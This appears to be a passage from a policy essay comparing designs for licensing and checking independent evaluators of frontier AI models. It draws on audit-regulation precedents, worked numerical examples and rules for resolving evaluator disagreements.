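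The July version of the FRONTIER Act had few penalties for IVOs besides revocation. Its fines for breaches of the verification rules fell on developers. It forbade IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but set no fine for doing so. It also protected licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by their own wilful misconduct. General laws against lying to the government would still have applied, but a merely careless IVO had little to fear except losing its licence. The immunity might have persuaded cautious firms to apply, but it removed another penalty that works when revocation doesn't.

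Regulators can also narrow a licence. OSHA ties each laboratory's recognition to particular sites and test standards, so it could withdraw a laboratory's right to test heaters and leave the rest of its recognition in place. An AI regulator could similarly stop an evaluator from testing models for biological risks but let it continue testing them for hacking risks. This works only if someone else can test for biological risks, and with so few specialists there may be nobody. Narrowing a licence also suits incompetence better than dishonesty, because an evaluator that has lied about one risk may well have lied about others.

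If Calder has to close, the regulator could wind it down gradually. Calder would take no new clients, finish its current assessments under supervision, and hand over its records and tests. A second team would repeat a sample of Calder's assessments, including some that had already ended in a pass. Much of a failed firm's capacity can survive if competitors hire its staff, as happened with Andersen. An AI evaluator might lose more of its capacity, because developers could hire its staff at higher pay than other evaluators offer.

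The regulator also has to decide what developers may do while they have no evaluator. It could give them a few months to find another and let them continue to offer models that Calder had examined, but not release more capable ones. A general exemption would be easier to administer, but a developer might then welcome the closure of its evaluator.

Finally, the government could keep its own evaluator in reserve. If CAISI or a similar body could take over Calder's assessments for six months, the regulator could credibly threaten to close Calder. Of the three federal proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE AI Act relies on government testers who could fill this role.

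A reserve team of public testers would have to evaluate some frontier models every year to keep its skills up to date, perhaps by repeating part of each IVO's work. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but a licensed IVO would have carried them out. Giving some of these repeats to the public team would also produce evidence about which IVOs deserved to lose their licences. In the earlier example, Orrin could do six of the ten assessments, so the public team would need capacity for at least the other four to make closing Calder a realistic threat.

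## Designs that use more than one evaluator, compared

To involve more than one evaluator, lawmakers could have a public team repeat private evaluators' tests, license everyone who qualifies, have two evaluators sign one report or write separate ones, assign evaluators in rotation, or divide the work by type of risk. They could also protect outside researchers who work alongside a few evaluators with deep access. A single law could combine several of these designs.

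Open licensing is the simplest design. The regulator publishes its criteria, licenses every applicant that meets them, and removes evaluators whose work falls short. Developers can hire any licensed evaluator. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California moved in this direction in September 2026 by enacting a new version of SB 813, under which an organization can earn official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to hire a designated evaluator. Open licensing makes a bad evaluator easier to replace, but developers can still shop for a lenient one.

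### One report with two signatures

In a joint evaluation, Calder and Orrin would plan the tests together and divide them up. Each would run its share and review the other's evidence. They would then sign one report, which would state any disagreement.

Listed companies in France have had their accounts audited in roughly this way since 1966. *Joint Audit in France* (2022), by H3C, then the country's audit regulator, explains that each auditor must understand the whole company and assess its main risks, even though they split the detailed work. The regulator presumes the split is balanced if neither auditor does more than 60% of the work, and unbalanced if one does more than 70%.

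Denmark also required two auditors but never said how to divide the work. In a survey that H3C cites, one firm took over 80% of the fees in more than half of the audits. Danes began to talk of the "lunch auditor", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed. *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, by H3C's successor H2A, says that such cases were apparently not widespread. Parliament voted in 2001 to end the requirement. In 2005, 68% of listed companies chose a single auditor, rising to 98% by 2019. Most companies evidently didn't think a second auditor was worth the money, although audited companies may not be the best judges of that.

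It's unclear whether joint audits catch more problems. H3C credits them with exposing problems at the French companies Vivendi Universal and Marionnaud, but it was defending a system it supervised. Researchers usually measure audit quality indirectly, by looking for signs that managers have adjusted the estimates in their accounts to flatter profits. *Mandatory joint audit and audit quality* found about as many of these signs at large French companies as at others in Europe, and some evidence that French audits were worse. *Joint Audits* (2018) found that a more even split of the work in France was associated with lower quality and higher fees, which weakens the case for the 60% rule. *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), calls the evidence inconclusive. H3C cites estimates that a joint audit costs 10% to 30% more.

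A better argument for joint audits may be that they train new auditors. About 250 firms audit French listed companies, banks and similar bodies, though the five largest networks collected 88% of the fees in 2018. Britain considered sharing audits but never tested whether this would produce stronger competitors. In 2019 its competition authority recommended joint audits for most large listed companies, with at least one auditor from outside the Big Four. Ministers then preferred a "managed shared audit", in which a smaller firm would do part of the work, but AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform* reports that they dropped this too. In January 2026 the government abandoned its whole audit bill because of the cost to large companies, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026).

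In AI evaluation, a joint report can also make it harder to estimate how many failures remain undetected. If Calder and Orrin divide the tests between them, their results will overlap little, and the estimate depends on that overlap. Either evaluator may also talk the other out of a correct finding.

### Two separate reports

To get two independent opinions, the regulator would give Calder and Orrin the same saved version of the model, with the same access and time. They couldn't discuss their findings until both had filed their reports. The regulator would then publish both reports, without the dangerous details. Yale did much the same when it commissioned two independent reviews of Medtronic's data.

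Two separate evaluations cost about twice as much as one. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million. At that price, six developers would pay a total of $6 million for one audit each, $12 million for two separate audits each, or $6.6 million to $7.8 million for one joint audit each if the French estimates carried over. These sums are small for such companies. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the top tier of the July version of the FRONTIER Act covered developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Two audits a year would cost such a developer about 0.06% of that spending. Finding the staff would probably be harder than paying for the audits.

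### Assignment with rotation

Under this design, a public body draws Northmere's evaluator at random, pays it from a common fund and draws a new one after a fixed term. Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor and an oversight board decide whether to require rotation.

The Gujarat experiment supports assigning evaluators to developers. Rotation alone doesn't seem to achieve much, since Gujarat's old rules already required it and the audits were still unreliable. Longer terms give evaluators time to learn a developer's systems, and H3C argues that they can also make an auditor more independent, because the client can't dismiss it for raising concerns. A term of perhaps three to five years that the developer can't end early seems a reasonable compromise.

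### Specialists under a lead evaluator

Calder could instead take responsibility for the whole evaluation and hire specialists for the risks it can't test itself, such as biological weapons. The specialists would report to Calder, which would check for gaps and sign the final report. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed this and kept the lead IVO fully responsible.

Each specialist needs to see only part of the developer's confidential information, which helps security. But only one specialist examines each risk, and specialists may miss a failure that involves two fields. Brundage and colleagues also warn that the lead evaluator could be a front for a subcontractor that does all the real work but has a conflict of interest.

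*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggests leaving governance and security audits, along with some standard benchmark tests, to private auditors under public oversight. Public bodies could then concentrate on specialist tests that involve more sensitive information.

### Checking the evaluators

In a back-check design, a public team repeats a random sample of Calder's tests and investigates any difference too large to be chance. The sample has to be fairly large. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes repeating 2% of the results that organisations submit, whereas 20% of readings were repeated in Gujarat. Suppose Calder reports 160 test results and 16 are false. Repeating 2% of them, or about three tests, would have a 27% chance of including a false one. Repeating 20%, or 32 tests, would raise the chance to about 98%.

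Brundage and colleagues would go further and create a permanent "auditor of auditors" for AI. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. It would be a nonprofit, so it could pay higher salaries than a government agency, but government would approve its standards. It could accredit evaluators, fine them and revoke their credentials. To inspect an audit, it might have another evaluator repeat the work with the same access. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled it.

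Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after Enron's collapse. In nearly half of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2023, and in 39% in 2024, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. At BDO, a mid-sized firm, the rate fell from 86% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, according to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

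The latest results for the Big Four are harder to interpret. Their combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year, and Ernst & Young's fell from 28% to 5%. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, suggests that the regulator may have become lenient. He admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret.

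There are grounds for suspicion, though. The SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, removed four of the PCAOB's five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The PCAOB's new chair used to work at Ernst & Young, as did the SEC's chief accountant. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision.

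The PCAOB is still active and created five enforcement units in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). But its recent history shows how easily one government can change an oversight body without abolishing it. Brundage and colleagues' plan to involve several governments would help, if Congress could be persuaded to accept it.

### Deep access for a few, protection for many

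The last design is graded access, in which a few approved evaluators examine the model in depth while outsiders test the public product under a safe harbour. When outsiders report a flaw, the approved evaluators investigate whether it has a deeper cause. This would find more kinds of failure than the approved evaluators could find alone, but outsiders couldn't check the approved evaluators' work on confidential systems.

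### How the designs compare

Judgements marked E in this table rest at least partly on a study or a real case, usually from another industry. Those marked A rest only on argument.

| Design | Independence from developers | Independence from government | Coverage | Security | Cost | Replacing a bad evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open licensing | Weak if developers choose (E) | Fairly strong (A) | Low if each developer hires one (A) | Fair (A) | Low (E) | Easy unless one firm dominates (E) |
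| Joint report | No clear gain (E) | Fairly strong (A) | Slightly better than one evaluator (A) | Fair (A) | 10–30% extra (E) | Fairly easy, since the partner remains (A) |
| Separate reports | Moderate (A) | Fairly strong (A) | High if methods differ (E) | Fair (A) | About double (A) | Fairly easy (A) |
| Assignment with rotation | Strong (E) | Depends on who runs the draw (A) | Low each year, wider over time (A) | Weaker as more evaluators learn secrets (A) | Moderate (A) | Easy if the pool is large (A) |
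| Division by risk area | Depends on who hires the lead (A) | Fairly strong (A) | Broad, with one look at each risk (A) | Good (A) | Moderate (A) | Hard where specialists are few (A) |
| Public back-checks | Strong (E) | Moderate at best (E) | Little new (A) | Fair (A) | Moderate (A) | Easier with a public team in reserve (A) |
| Deep access plus protected outsiders | Strong for outsiders (A) | Strong for outsiders (A) | High for public products (E) | Good if few have deep access (A) | Moderate (A) | Hard for deep evaluators (A) |

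Most of the ratings in the table rest on argument, especially those for security. The number of Es also overstates the amount of evidence. Assignment and back-checks are both rated "strong" for independence from developers, but both ratings rely on a single experiment in Gujarat that tested them together.

### Six developers, with three or five licences

The number of licences can look adequate until the other rules apply. Suppose that Northmere and five other developers each need one evaluator for a new term, and that:

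- Rotation stops each developer from using its previous evaluator again.
- Each evaluator has a conflict of interest with two of the six developers, perhaps because it advises them on safety.
- The conflicts are spread as evenly as possible, and no developer has one with its previous evaluator.
- Each evaluator can test every kind of risk and handle three developers.
- The regulator closes Calder. Calder was eligible to work for two developers in the new term.
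- With five licences, those two developers are among the four that have two conflicts each.

| Eligible evaluators per developer | Three licences | Five licences |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 5 |
| After rotation | 2 | 4 |
| After conflicts of interest | 1 | 2 for four developers, 3 for two |
| After Calder closes | 1 for four developers, none for two | 1 for two developers, 2 for two, 3 for two |

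With three licences, two developers have nobody to hire and the others have no choice. With five, every developer still has at least one evaluator. To guarantee each developer k evaluators after closing one, the regulator needs

L ≥ k + r + c + 1

licences, where r is the number of evaluators that rotation excludes for each developer and c is the most conflicts any developer has. With r = 1 and c = 2, one evaluator per developer requires five licences and two require six. Connecticut's limit of five would therefore be too low for a compulsory system with two evaluators per developer, even if only one of the two rotated at a time.

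Large companies already have this problem with their audits. At an H3C event in 2021, one participant thought it very unlikely that the bank HSBC could change its auditor. Few firms had the necessary global reach, and the other Big Four firms already advised the bank. AI evaluators could be similarly scarce within each field. A regulator might license five evaluators but have only two that can test for biological risks.

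### When evaluators disagree

Disagreements between evaluators will probably be common. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied several automatic scoring methods to the same 2,160 agent runs. A benchmark's own scoring and an AI judge agreed on only 56% of them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its models. One model flagged 48% of the responses as problematic, while the other two each flagged about 36%. Both studies compared automated judges rather than organisations, but evaluators often use such tools.

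When two evaluators disagree, a regulator can publish both verdicts and leave the decision to the developer, ask a third evaluator to decide, or act on the more cautious verdict. Suppose each evaluator wrongly passes 20% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 20% | 10% |
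| Publish both; developer releases if either passes | 36% | 1% |
| Third evaluator decides when two disagree | 10% | 3% |
| Hold the model if either fails it | 4% | 19% |

Publishing both verdicts costs little and lets customers see when the evaluators disagree. But if the developer then relies on the favourable one, dangerous models pass more often than they would with a single evaluator.

A third evaluator makes both kinds of error less common, but requires another evaluation and causes a delay. In this example, the regulator would need a third evaluator for 32% of dangerous models and 18% of safe ones. Kalkar and colleagues propose a panel of evaluators that took no part in the original work, paid from a reserve in the common fund. Any issue the panel couldn't resolve would stay visible in the record. With only three licences, though, there may be no eligible third evaluator.

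Acting on the more cautious verdict is quick and prevents the largest number of dangerous releases, but it holds back almost one in five safe models. It also lets one overcautious or hostile evaluator block a developer. If the evaluators share blind spots, these numbers overstate how many dangerous models the rule catches.

A combination of these designs would probably work best for severe risks. The regulator would delay the release for a short, fixed period while a third evaluator tried to reproduce the reported failure on the same version of the model, and then publish all three reports. If the third evaluator reproduced the failure, the developer would have to fix it before release. If the evaluators agreed on the facts but not on the level of danger, a third opinion might not help much, and the regulator would have to decide and publish its reasons.

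Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators should be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a verdict. The regulator should treat such a report as a reason to hold the release, because otherwise a developer could gain by withholding information from the stricter evaluator.
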